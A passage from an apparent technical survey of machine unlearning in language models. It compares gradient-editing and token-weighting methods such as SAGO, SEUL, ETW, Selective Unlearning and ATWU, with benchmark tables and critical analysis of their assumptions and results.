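| WMDP biology, NPO | 64.4 / 59.8 | 30.5 / 38.2 | 32.9 / 55.4 | 30.0 / 56.0 |
| WMDP biology, SimNPO | 64.4 / 59.8 | 26.1 / 26.7 | 28.7 / 56.4 | 28.2 / 57.4 |
| WMDP computer security, gradient ascent | 44.4 / 59.8 | 24.7 / 55.6 | 27.0 / 58.5 | 26.2 / 59.7 |
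| RWKU, gradient ascent | 83.2 / 85.1 | 10.7 / 15.5 | 2.3 / 18.8 | 3.9 / 32.1 |
| RWKU, SimNPO | 83.2 / 85.1 | 9.0 / 44.9 | 13.3 / 53.5 | 12.9 / 56.9 |

Editing the gradient clearly helped preserve general ability on the biology task, where two of the plain sums had reduced MMLU to roughly chance. Part of the gain may reflect weak baselines, because the plain sums appear to have kept their default weights while Xiao and colleagues adjusted the other methods to match their forgetting. Huu-Tien and colleagues also reached 28.8% on biology with RMU on the same model, losing only 1.3 points on MMLU without editing any gradients.

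SAGO outperforms PCGrad by about one point on WMDP. Xiao and colleagues' claim that SAGO always follows the retain gradient more closely than PCGrad cannot hold in general. When the forget and retain gradients have the same sign for every weight, SAGO uses only the forget gradient, while PCGrad also adds the retain gradient. In their measurements, SAGO's average cosine similarity to the retain gradient is slightly higher, at 0.57 against 0.52 for PCGrad.

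On RWKU, SAGO still left the model with far less knowledge of related subjects than it had before unlearning. A gradient edit protects only what the retain gradient represents, and here the retain set consisted of articles about other people. On the computer-security task, even the plain sum's combined gradient had an average cosine of 0.42 with the retain gradient, yet MMLU accuracy fell by four points, so avoiding conflict with a sample of Wikipedia text evidently does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities.

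Wang and colleagues also identify the quality of the retain data as a critical limit. When there is no retain data, they offer a variant called TRU, which fine-tunes the model on a forget example and then subtracts the resulting weight change after adjusting it to avoid harming the other forget examples. This should help protect whatever the forget texts have in common, including their structural tokens. On the 5% TOFU split with Llama-2-7B, TRU kept a utility of 0.53 out of an original 0.63, compared with 0.49 for NPO without retain data, and its forget quality was also better.

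The edit can also apply to whole components of a network. *CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) divides the attention heads and feed-forward modules of a recommendation model into those that matter for the forget set, for the retain set or for both, and updates each group by a different rule. The paper reports better removal and utility than the baselines achieve. Its models only answer "yes" or "no" to whether a user will like an item, so the results provide little evidence about long answers with overlapping words.

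Sondej and colleagues tested whether avoiding conflict also makes removal harder to reverse. Their method, MUDMAN, periodically copies the model, trains the copy on the forget set, and takes the forget gradient from the copy in order to find harmful abilities that have become dormant in the main model but that an attacker could revive. MUDMAN rescales this gradient to a fixed length and applies Disruption Masking using a moving average of retain gradients. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on forget-set text before measuring the result.

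The Disruption Masking experiments used three small models of up to about a billion parameters and tried to remove either Python skill or biological knowledge. Each variant had its own search over hundreds of settings. In the main ablation, runs that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05 were rejected. Removing Disruption Masking hurt results much more than removing either of the other two components, whose benefit varied between tests. The reported advantage over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker, is 40%, but the version of TAR tested omits its first stage, which adds noise to hidden states.

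Masking may have helped because, when fewer updates damage the retain set, training can push the forget loss further before the retain loss reaches its cap. Sondej and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, so this does not establish that the knowledge was gone. They acknowledge that a better test would fine-tune the model on some of the removed facts and check whether others return. They also recommend examining the forget loss token by token, since a few unwanted tokens can produce a high average while others remain easy to predict. Projection and sign masks cannot correct this because they act only after the gradients of all the tokens have been summed.

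## Choosing tokens by overlap, word lists, assistant models or probabilities

Token weights act on each word separately, unlike projection and sign masks. The difficulty is deciding which tokens carry the targeted content. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a TOFU question about the favoured genre of a fictional author, Aysha Al-Hashim. The answer, slightly shortened, is "Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired". Only the last two words answer the question, so a good rule gives them high weights and the other seven low weights.

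### The token-weighted loss

For gradient ascent at the output, the token-weighted forget loss on an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Setting every $w_t$ to 1 gives ordinary gradient ascent. If the token weights depend on the model's predictions, training has to treat them as constants, because otherwise it could lower the loss by changing them.

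The divisor $Z$ sets the weight of each token that a mask keeps. If a mask keeps only "Love" and "Inspired", setting $Z = 9$ gives each word the same weight as under plain gradient ascent and makes the total forget loss smaller, while $Z = 2$ gives each word 4.5 times that weight. A mask can therefore seem to preserve utility only because it weakens the forget loss. Koh and colleagues avoid this by rescaling their weights to add up to $n$, while *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), which selects tokens by attribution, deliberately concentrates the update on fewer tokens.

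### Shared words and words that another model picks

The simplest rule gives zero weight to any word that also occurs in a chosen retain text. If the retain answer is the invented sentence "Vasquez predominantly wrote in the genre of true crime", the rule keeps the weight on "Al-Hashim", "Love" and "Inspired". It assumes that shared words contain no private information. If Vasquez also wrote Love Inspired novels, the rule would ignore both words of the secret, even though the model has to forget their link to Al-Hashim. It would still give weight to Al-Hashim's name, a rare word that the question already contains.

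A second language model can pick the words instead. In an early test of this, *Towards Transfer Unlearning* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2024) used hate speech against women. GPT-4 marked the toxic or biased word in each sentence, and GPT-2 unlearned only the marked words. After 50 training steps, GPT-2 preferred the stereotyped version of a sentence about gender in 56.1% of test pairs, down from 58.4%, where 50% would mean no preference. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 29.9 to 30.7. The model therefore lost little ability and little bias. Its preference for stereotypes about race and religion also fell by a few points, even though the training text concerned women. The method takes its name from masked language modelling, in which a model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, but GPT-2 uses only the words before it. In a sentence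 containing "you let the women vote", GPT-4 marked "women", so the loss makes that word less likely after "you let the" without taking the later word "vote" into account.

Zhou and colleagues offer a cheaper alternative to the GPT-4 labels. They hide each word of the answer in turn and have DistilBERT, a small model that reads the text on both sides of the gap, predict it from the question and the rest of the answer. They label the word as general if the prediction is correct and as unwanted otherwise. DistilBERT can copy "Al-Hashim" from the question and would probably miss "Love", but it might also predict "mostly" instead of "predominantly", which would label a harmless adverb as unwanted. The rule assumes that private content is unpredictable from its surroundings, which fails when an answer repeats itself. In "She wrote Love Inspired novels, and Love Inspired made her famous", DistilBERT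 can use each mention to predict the other, so the rule could label both as general.

Zhou and colleagues' full method selects tokens, trains on the general words, and replaces NPO with a loss that directly lowers the logits of the unwanted words. They tested the combination on MUSE, a benchmark in which the model must forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. On the news task with a retain loss, the model's score on questions about the articles it was meant to forget fell from 63.7 to 54.7. A model that had never seen the articles scored 31.7, so a good deal of the knowledge evidently survived.

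### Two assistant models with different training data

Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, select tokens by comparing two assistant models. In the main version of their method, Selective Unlearning (SU), one assistant trains on the forget and retain sets together and the other on the retain set alone. SU selects a token if

$$|p_{\text{full}}(y_t) - p_{\text{retain}}(y_t)| > \gamma$$

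where each $p$ is the probability that an assistant gives to the token after the preceding text. Both assistants should predict "in the genre of" well, because the answers about retained authors contain it too. Only the one trained on the forget set should predict "Love". SU applies gradient ascent to a window of five tokens around each selected token, and ordinary training to the retain set.

The assistants are either n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences, or fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B. An n-gram assistant takes up only about 20 megabytes. Wan and colleagues used three-word sequences for TOFU and five-word sequences for the MUSE news articles. They tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.9 and chose 0.9 for TOFU and 0.8 for MUSE.

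A threshold of 0.9 is strict because one assistant must give the word a probability above 0.9 and the other must give it one below 0.1. A three-word model predicts "Love" using only the words "genre of". Many authors' answers contain those two words, so even the fully trained assistant splits its probability among many genres, and "Love" fails the test. "Inspired" passes if it always follows "of Love" in the forget set and "of Love" never appears in the retain set. The window around "Inspired" then adds "of" and "Love" to the selection. Wan and colleagues report that the window helped to remove whole phrases, but their pseudo-code, read literally, adds the two tokens after a selected one and then deletes them unless they also pass the test.

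For TOFU with the Mistral assistants, the best setting instead compared the fully trained assistant with one trained only on the forget set, and selected the tokens on which their scores differed by less than 0.9. Both assistants have trained on the forget answers, so they should predict nearly every word well, including "wrote" and "genre". If the scores are probabilities, as in the formula, this setting selects almost every token. The method is then close to plain gradient ascent with a retain loss, and its result is weak evidence about token selection.

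Wan and colleagues started from the public TOFU and MUSE models, used TOFU's 10% split, and compared SU with six baselines. The table shows the most informative baselines. The row for the retrained model comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose scores for the original MUSE model match those in the table. The first MUSE column measures how closely the model's continuation matches a forgotten article when the model is given the article's opening. The first TOFU column measures how much of the wording of the forgotten answers the model produces. The last three columns are truth ratios, here oriented so that higher is better.

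| Method | MUSE: forgotten text | MUSE: forget questions | MUSE: retain questions | TOFU: forgotten answers | TOFU: retained authors | TOFU: real authors | TOFU: world facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Retrained model | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.55 | – | – | – | – |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
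| NPO + KL | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| SU, n-gram assistants | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| SU, Mistral assistants | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Gradient ascent with retain training is the fairest baseline for SU, because SU adds only token selection to it. Selection raised the score on retained text by 0.02 or 0.03 on MUSE and by 0.05 or 0.09 on TOFU, while the scores for real authors and world facts fell. Both NPO variants in the table retained more on MUSE than SU did, although Wan and colleagues claim that SU retains more than the baselines. They argue that those methods fail to forget, but NPO with KL came close to the retrained model on both measures of forgetting, whereas SU scored far below it.

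SU also damaged the model's output on forget questions. When asked for an unlearned TOFU author's name, the version with n-gram assistants printed a row of the letter S. A model that had never seen the author would presumably write a normal sentence with a wrong name. After unlearning on MUSE, the same version scored 26% on MMLU, about chance. Gradient ascent with retain training scored 21%, and the Mistral version scored 19%.

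The selection rule relies on the retain-only assistant giving the secret a low probability. If the secret is whether an author is a man or a woman, that assistant will give the right word a probability of about 0.5, so the difference cannot reach 0.8. The rule also relies on the retain set covering whatever general knowledge the forget text contains. If a news article in the forget set mentions that Canberra is the capital of Australia and no article in the retain set does, the assistants can differ on "Canberra" as much as on private information.

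### The probability of the right word

The remaining rules need no assistant models because they take their weights from the model's own predictions. The table applies four of them to the Al-Hashim sentence, using invented probabilities. After "Al-Hashim", the model gives "predominantly" a probability of 0.6 and "mostly" 0.4. After "genre of", it gives "Love" 0.6 and divides the remaining 0.4 evenly among 50 other genres.

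| Word | Probability | Entropy | SEUL | WGA ($\beta = 1$) | SatImp | ETW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Hashim | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.15 |
| predominantly | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.031 | 1.72 |
| wrote | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.51 |
| in, the, genre, of (each) | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.15 |
| Love | 0.60 | 2.24 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.031 | 5.74 |
| Inspired | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.26 |

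*Selective Forgetting* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents SEUL, which assumes that private details are rare in the training data and that the original model therefore gives them low probability. SEUL selects each token whose log-probability is below a threshold, such as the average for the text, and fills short gaps between selected tokens. In the Al-Hashim sentence, it selects "Love", but it also selects "predominantly" and misses "Inspired", which is nearly certain after "Love". Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested SEUL without a retain loss on 200-token passages that language models had memorised. With Llama-2-7B, accuracy in predicting the sensitive tokens fell from 58.2% to 12.3% with SEUL and to 22.3% with gradient ascent on every token. Perplexity on dialogue rose from 9.0 to 16.3 with SEUL and to 21.0 with full gradient ascent.

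The SEUL paper also compares the method's selections with those of two human annotators on 50 passages. The annotators marked 3.1% of the text as sensitive. SEUL selected 13.7% and covered 72% of the marked spans, so more than three-quarters of its selection was unmarked text. ChatGPT covered 75% of the spans while selecting 9.5% of the text, and a named-entity recognizer covered only 5%. SEUL's utility gains therefore cannot come from precise selection alone, and leaving 86% of the text out of the forget loss probably helps by itself.

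Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, separate two reasons for giving a token a high weight. One is importance, meaning that the token carries the content. They labelled the important tokens of TOFU by hand and found that these tended to have low probability. The other is saturation. A token that the model still predicts confidently has not been unlearned, so it should keep a high weight until its probability falls. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) does this with the weight $p^{\beta}$. Their own method, SatImp, multiplies the two ideas:

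$$w_t = p_t^{\beta_1}(1 - p_t)^{\beta_2}$$

With the TOFU settings, $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the weight is highest at a probability of 5/6, so "wrote" gets more weight than "Love" in the example. No weight can exceed 0.07, and the formula does not rescale the weights, so part of the method's high utility may come from a weaker forget loss. On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, SatImp reduced a score for how readily the model reproduces answers from 0.85 to 0.003 on forgotten answers and from 0.85 to 0.69 on retained answers. With NPO, the scores were 0.11 and 0.58, respectively. Smooth weights also worked better than selecting only the most or least probable tokens, which is some evidence against zero-or-one masks in general.

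### Entropy and the full prediction

"Predominantly" and "Love" have the same probability in the example, so SEUL, WGA and SatImp cannot tell them apart. Koh and colleagues look at the model's whole prediction instead. Entropy measures how widely it spreads over the vocabulary:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

For a right word with probability 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 if a single other word takes the rest. It would be about 5.3 if 100,000 words shared the rest equally. Koh and colleagues assume that structural words leave little doubt, while a word that carries a fact has many plausible alternatives. Their method, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), sets

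$$w_t = \frac{n H_t}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}$$

"Love" then gets more than three times the weight of "predominantly". ETW divides the logits by a temperature before computing the entropy. A temperature above 1 flattens the predicted distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. The temperature matters on TOFU because the trained model gives the secrets very high probabilities. Before unlearning, the 1-billion-parameter model gave the fact-carrying tokens an average probability of 0.957.

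To test the assumption, Koh and colleagues compared the weights with Yang and colleagues' hand labels on the 10% split. They measured how often a randomly chosen important token outranks a randomly chosen structural one, where guessing would score 0.5. The weight $1 - p$ scored 0.66, the highest among rules based on the right word's probability. ETW beat every alternative by at least 0.06, including masks that select all nouns or all named entities. In the full Al-Hashim answer, these masks also marked words that repeat the question, such as the author's name.

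The unlearning experiments combined each weighting with gradient ascent and ordinary training on the retain set. Three Llama models had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU. These are the results for 10%, with forget quality converted from the logarithms that the paper reports:

| Method | 1B: forget quality | 1B: utility lost | 3B: forget quality | 3B: utility lost | 7B: forget quality | 7B: utility lost |
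|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 | 4.3% | below 0.001 | 4.4% | below 0.001 | 1.3% |
| NPO | 0.094 | 6.6% | 0.078 | 4.3% | 0.468 | 6.3% |
| Nouns only | 0.002 | 3.5% | below 0.001 | 5.0% | below 0.001 | 0.1% |
| WGA | 0.005 | 5.4% | below 0.001 | 2.6% | below 0.001 | 1.7% |
| SatImp | 0.001 | 5.3% | below 0.001 | 3.2% | below 0.001 | 2.5% |
| ETW | 0.322 | 3.5% | 0.468 | 3.7% | 0.010 | 1.8% |

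On the two smaller models, only ETW and NPO passed the 0.05 threshold, and ETW lost less utility. On the 7-billion-parameter model, NPO passed but lost more utility than ETW, which failed. When the models had to forget 5%, ETW passed on all three. Several other methods also passed on the smallest model, where SatImp lost slightly less utility than ETW.

A second measure, the average probability of the important tokens, supports ETW more directly. After the 1-billion-parameter model had unlearned 10% of TOFU, this probability was 0.415 with ETW, the same as in the retrained model. It was 0.578 with gradient ascent and 0.568 with NPO. For the 5% split, it was 0.384 in the retrained model, 0.365 with ETW and 0.309 with gradient ascent, which had made the answers too unlikely.

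Tuning may account for part of the lead. Koh and colleagues chose each method's settings by the product of the utility lost and the negative logarithm of forget quality, which requires a retrained model. This choice matters for ETW because larger forget sets needed higher temperatures.

ETW's advantage nearly disappeared on WMDP. Koh and colleagues used StableLM Zephyr 3B and compared methods at settings that reduced MMLU accuracy from 45% to about 35%. ETW lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 36.5% on biology and from 35.8% to 29.8% on computer security. The mask that selects named entities also lowered biology accuracy to 36.5%, and it lowered computer security accuracy slightly further, to 28.6%.

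Entropy cannot distinguish uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about wording. If a dozen adverbs fitted after "Al-Hashim" and only two genres were plausible after "genre of", ETW would give "predominantly" more weight than "Love". ETW also gives little weight to a secret that the model predicts with near certainty, such as a memorised door code. A higher temperature can help only if the model assigns more probability to alternatives to the code than to alternatives to structural words.

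The weights also change during training, because ETW computes them from the current model. Suppose that the probability of "Love" falls from 0.6 to 0.05 and the 50 other genres share the rest equally. The entropy at that position rises from 2.24 to 3.92, and the word's weight rises from 5.7 to 6.8. WGA would have reduced the weight from 0.60 to 0.05. Unlike WGA and NPO, ETW therefore doesn't reduce the weight of an answer because it has become improbable, although its weights can't add up to more than $n$.

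### Whether confident tokens deserve more weight

SEUL excludes words that the model predicts well, while WGA gives them the most weight. The reasons are compatible because SEUL uses the original model's predictions once, to locate private content, whereas WGA uses the current model's predictions to measure how much remains to be unlearned. At the first training step, though, the two rules give the most weight to different words.

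The hand labels support SEUL's assumption about where the content is. WGA ranks tokens in the reverse order of $1 - p$, so a score of 0.66 for one implies 0.34 for the other. But locating the content better does not guarantee better unlearning. Yang and colleagues compared weights based on their hand labels with weights based on saturation. In one set of runs, the saturation weights preserved more and removed slightly less. In another, with Llama-2-7B, they scored 0.39 on retained answers and 0.06 on forgotten ones, while the hand-label weights scored 0.41 and 0.09. Multiplying the two weights raised the retained score to 0.43 and kept the forgotten score at 0.06, so the two ideas may complement each other.

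The published results don't show which paper's rule works best. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used memorised web text and their own measures of sensitive tokens. Yang and colleagues used TOFU but regard forget quality as unsuitable, because it only measures how far the model differs from a retrained one. Koh and colleagues rely on forget quality. For SatImp on the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, Yang and colleagues report a forget quality of $2.2 \times 10^{-17}$, and Koh and colleagues report 0.088. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Koh and colleagues tuned SatImp partly for forget quality, which may explain much of the gap. A fair test would evaluate all the rules with the same divisor $Z$ and tuning procedure, using both kinds of measure.

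### Only the first tokens of each secret

A language model generates an answer in order, so blocking the start of a secret may be enough to block the rest. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents PALU, a method that first marks the sensitive spans with DistilBERT or GPT-4, as Zhou and colleagues do. It then applies its forget loss to the first three tokens of each span. The later tokens of the span get no loss, and a KL term protects the words outside it. Instead of using gradient ascent, PALU pulls the 5,000 largest logits towards a common value, which makes the leading candidates about equally likely.

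On the 5% split with Llama-3.1-8B, PALU reached a forget quality of 0.92 and a utility of 0.62, compared with 0.72 and 0.59 for Zhou and colleagues' method. With Llama-2-7B, Zhai and colleagues also tried applying the loss to a fixed share of each span. Forget quality was 0.14 with the first quarter, 0.69 with half, 0.63 with the whole span and 0.71 with three tokens. The last three figures are too close to rank without repeated runs, but they suggest that applying the loss to later tokens adds little on TOFU, where many secrets are a name or short phrase that three tokens largely cover.

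PALU assumes that the model will have to produce the beginning itself. But a user who knows the opening words of a long secret, such as a paragraph of a private letter, can supply them, and PALU does not directly train the model to forget what follows. PALU also made the forgotten answers less probable than ordinary unseen ones, which could reveal what someone had removed. On a test that uses loss to distinguish forgotten text from unseen text, where 0.5 means no difference, PALU scored 0.14 with Llama-3.1-8B and the retrained model scored 0.36.

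### Harmful instructions made of ordinary words

These rules suit facts about invented authors, because only a few words contain the information to be unlearned. But in "You should cut the alarm wire", every word is common and might appear in an electrician's manual, so a mask that removes any word found in Wikipedia would leave nothing to unlearn. Comparing the answer with the refusal works better, but it also selects "the" for unlearning.

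Assistant models may miss harmful words because harmful advice often draws on ordinary knowledge. An assistant that never saw the forget set may already predict "wire" after "cut the alarm", and SU would then skip the word. Entropy may also favor the wrong word. A model that might either comply or refuse can be most uncertain at its first word, where many openings are possible, and ETW would then concentrate on "You", which also begins the refusal. A person or a capable model such as GPT-4 can mark "cut", "alarm" and "wire", but the unlearned model could still give the same advice in other words.

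Few of the experiments address this kind of text, because Lu and colleagues removed hateful language and WMDP contains only multiple-choice questions. These rules also set token weights without measuring whether unlearning a token would harm performance on the retain set, whereas *Learning What to Forget* (2026) derives the weights from the forget and retain losses together.

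## Choosing tokens by attribution or by conflict with the retain objective

In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion classify tokens by how unlearning them affects the retain loss. A token is forget-specific if training can drive its forget loss down while the retain loss stays near its best possible value; otherwise it is structural. Their method, alternating token-weighted unlearning (ATWU), learns the token weights during unlearning, without labels or assistant models. In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou choose tokens without using the retain set. They hide the nouns in a question and look for answer tokens whose probability changes.

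### Retain conflict and the recovery theorem

Let $R(\theta)$ be the total retain loss and $R^*$ the lowest value that any weights can give it. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the forget loss on token $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest value that the forget loss can take on any token. The retain conflict of a set $A$ of forget tokens is

$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta\Big[R(\theta) - R^* + \sum_{i\in A}\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\big)\Big]$$

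A conflict of zero means that some model has the best possible retain loss and has fully unlearned every token in $A$. A gradient conflict, by contrast, concerns only a small step from the current weights. Adding a token to $A$ adds a nonnegative term, so a set's conflict is never lower than that of any of its subsets.

Take the last four words of "Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired" as the whole forget set, with these invented conflicts:

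| Tokens | Retain conflict |
|---|---|
| Love | 0.1 |
| Inspired | 0.1 |
| genre | 0.9 |
| of | 1.2 |
| Love and Inspired | 0.2 |
| genre, with either Love or Inspired | 1.0 |
| of, with either Love or Inspired | 1.3 |
| genre and of | 1.8 |

The separation assumption is that the forget tokens divide into a forget-specific set $F$ and a structural set $S$ such that, for some $\varepsilon \ge 0$ and $\delta > 0$,

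$$\kappa(F) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(\{i\}) \ge \varepsilon + \delta \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

The forget-specific tokens must have low conflict as a group, and each structural token must have high conflict individually. The example satisfies both conditions with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.7$.

Measuring the conflict of each token separately would take a full training run per token. Yüce and colleagues instead minimise one objective over both the model's weights and the choice of exactly $k$ tokens:

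$$\min_{\theta,\ |A| = k}\Big[R(\theta) + \sum_{i \in A}\ell_i(\theta)\Big]$$

Fixing $k$ is necessary because the forget loss in ATWU is never positive, so selecting one more token could never raise the objective.

Their recovery theorem holds under the separation assumption. If $k$ is no larger than the number of forget-specific tokens, every global minimum selects only forget-specific tokens, and if $k$ equals that number, every global minimum selects all of them.

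The theorem follows from the lowest achievable loss for a given set $A$ of $k$ tokens, which is $R^* + k\,\ell_{\min} + \kappa(A)$. The first two terms are the same for every set of that size, so the set with the lowest conflict minimizes the loss. Any $k$ forget-specific tokens have a conflict of at most $\varepsilon$, while any set containing a structural token has at least $\varepsilon + \delta$. With $k = 2$, "Love" and "Inspired" have the lowest conflict, 0.2, and the next-best pair has 1.0. With $k = 3$, the selection has to include "genre" or "of", so the theorem no longer applies.

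### How ATWU learns the weights

ATWU computes the token weight from the hidden state $h_t$ with a linear scorer:

$$z_t = \sigma(w\cdot h_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w$ starts at zero, so every token begins with a weight of 0.5. The full objective is

$$\alpha R(\theta) + \gamma\sum_t z_t\, p_t^{\beta z_t}\log p_t + \lambda_H\sum_t H(z_t) + \lambda_\rho\,(\bar z - \rho)^2$$

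where $p_t$ is the probability of the token to be forgotten. The factor $p_t^{\beta z_t}$ plays the part of WGA's weight. $H(z_t)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability $z_t$, and it pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The last term keeps the average weight $\bar z$ near a chosen budget $\rho$.

Training alternates between updating the model with the scorer fixed and updating the scorer with the model fixed. The retain loss is constant during a scorer update and contributes no gradient, so conflict with the retain objective can influence the scores only through the model. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of both "genre" and "Love", the retain loss raises the probability of "genre" again, and the scorer learns from the difference.

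This fits what Yüce and colleagues found when they trained the scorer on fixed models. The scorer failed to find the fact-carrying words on the original TOFU model, which predicts nearly all the forget answers perfectly, but found most of them on a model that was never trained on the forget set.

### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

The theorem concerns global minima when each token's weight is chosen separately as zero or one. ATWU instead takes gradient steps and uses one scorer for all tokens, and the experimenter has to guess the budget $\rho$. Yüce and colleagues also prove that fractional weights lead to the same solution if the two penalties are large enough. But the budget penalty their proof requires grows with at least the cube of the number of forget tokens, whereas the experiments use fixed coefficients of 1 for the entropy penalty and 15 for the budget penalty. They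 acknowledge that the separation may hold only approximately in natural language, and that the theorem does not cover the method when the score is in the exponent.

The forget loss is a less obvious problem. Plain gradient ascent has no lowest value, so it leaves retain conflict undefined. With a weight of 1, ATWU's loss is $p^\beta\log p$, which does have a minimum, at

$$p = e^{-1/\beta}$$

On TOFU, $\beta$ is 7 and the loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.87, so a model that minimises it has not forgotten "Love". Below that point, minimising the formula as written would make the word more likely again. The measured forgetting was much stronger than this, so the code probably treats $p^\beta$ as a constant when it computes gradients. In that case, training does not minimise the loss to which the theorem applies. A loss such as $-\log(1-p)$, which falls towards its minimum as $p$ approaches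 zero, would better fit the intuition behind the theorem.

### Results on TOFU and RWKU

Yüce and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini judge answers to reworded questions, asked both alone and after a few examples from the retain set. Their forgetting score is the percentage fall in the highest judge score on each forget question. Retain damage is the percentage fall in the average judge score on material the model should keep. The net score is forgetting minus damage, with negative values set to zero. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 96% of a sample of 440 answers.

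The TOFU results are for the 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B. The RWKU results are for unlearning ten famous people at once from Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters). The forget set consisted of paragraphs about these people, while the test used questions.

| Method | TOFU: forgetting | TOFU: damage | TOFU: net | RWKU: forgetting | RWKU: damage | RWKU: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 39.7 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 81.9 | 36.7 | 45.2 |
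| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 8.5 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 51.8 | 29.7 | 22.1 |
| WGA | 66.8 | 4.8 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 26.1 | 51.9 |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 29.3 | 48.0 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | – | – | – |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 36.1 | 49.3 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 81.4 | 22.7 | 58.7 |

JensUn, which replaces both losses with a bounded measure of distance between predictions, comes closest to ATWU on TOFU. But it made the model's ordinary replies highly repetitive, and they scored 11% against the original model's replies, where 50% means equal quality. RMU is a more informative comparison because it weights all tokens equally, yet it came within six points of ATWU once the search had selected a loss at layer 4. Careful tuning of a fixed layer can therefore provide most of the benefit of learned token weights on this test.

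Each figure comes from a single run, and ATWU does not lead on every split. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to forget 1% of TOFU, ATWU had a net score of 50.0 and DPO had 70.6, although DPO did more harm to ordinary replies. Yüce and colleagues suggest that the split's 40 questions are too few to train the scorer well. On RWKU, the learned weights also helped other losses, raising the net score from 0 to 6.4 for DPO, from 8.5 to 18.9 for NPO and from 22.1 to 37.8 for SimNPO.

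In ablations with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, run on an earlier version of the code, the net score depended heavily on how the scorer was trained. Updating the scorer after every fifth model step gave a net score of 66.6, while updating it after every step gave 31.1. A scorer trained on the original model and then frozen gave 26.1. One taken from a finished ATWU run and frozen gave 71.6, so the scorer can stay fixed, but it must have been trained on a model that was partway through unlearning. Forgetting stayed near 50 without the budget penalty, compared with at least 65 when the penalty was used.

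### Perfect token labels

Yüce and colleagues checked the scores against the labels that Zhou and colleagues had obtained for TOFU answers. ATWU scored 75 at ranking labelled tokens above unlabelled ones, where guessing would score 50. Entropy, SatImp's importance weight and a noun mask scored 67 to 68, rules based on assistant models or a probability threshold scored 54 to 63, and WGA's weight scored 33. A linear scorer trained directly on the labels matched them closely after about a fifth of one pass through the data. A linear scorer can therefore represent the distinction, and ATWU's remaining errors come from learning it without labels.

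They then used the labels themselves as token weights. If these labels are correct, this shows how much a better selection rule could gain. The table gives net scores for the 1-billion-parameter model on the 10% split:

| Token weights | Gradient ascent | Loss with $p^\beta$ | Loss with $p^{\beta z}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 24.8 | 41.5 | – |
| ATWU scores | 27.2 | 58.5 | 78.1 |
| Perfect labels | 39.5 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

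Perfect labels added 14.7 points under plain gradient ascent and 44.7 under the loss with $p^\beta$. Under plain ascent, Koh and colleagues' entropy weighting scored 39.4, almost exactly the same as perfect labels. Better token selection could therefore do little for methods that use plain ascent unless they also changed the loss. Even with perfect labels, plain ascent keeps lowering the probability of words that the model has already forgotten, and this may affect retained answers.

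ATWU came within about eight points of the 86.2 reached with perfect labels. With the same loss as WGA, its token scores added 17.0 points, and putting the score in the exponent added another 19.6, more than half of its lead over WGA. Fractional weights or different labels might do better than 86.2, since that result comes from one model, one loss and one set of zero-or-one labels.

### Attribution by hiding the question's nouns

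Attribution aims to measure how much each answer token depends on the targeted knowledge. For a TOFU question $x$, Wu and Zhou mask all the nouns to get $\tilde x$, and compute

$$\Delta_t = \big|\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde x, y_{<t})\big|$$

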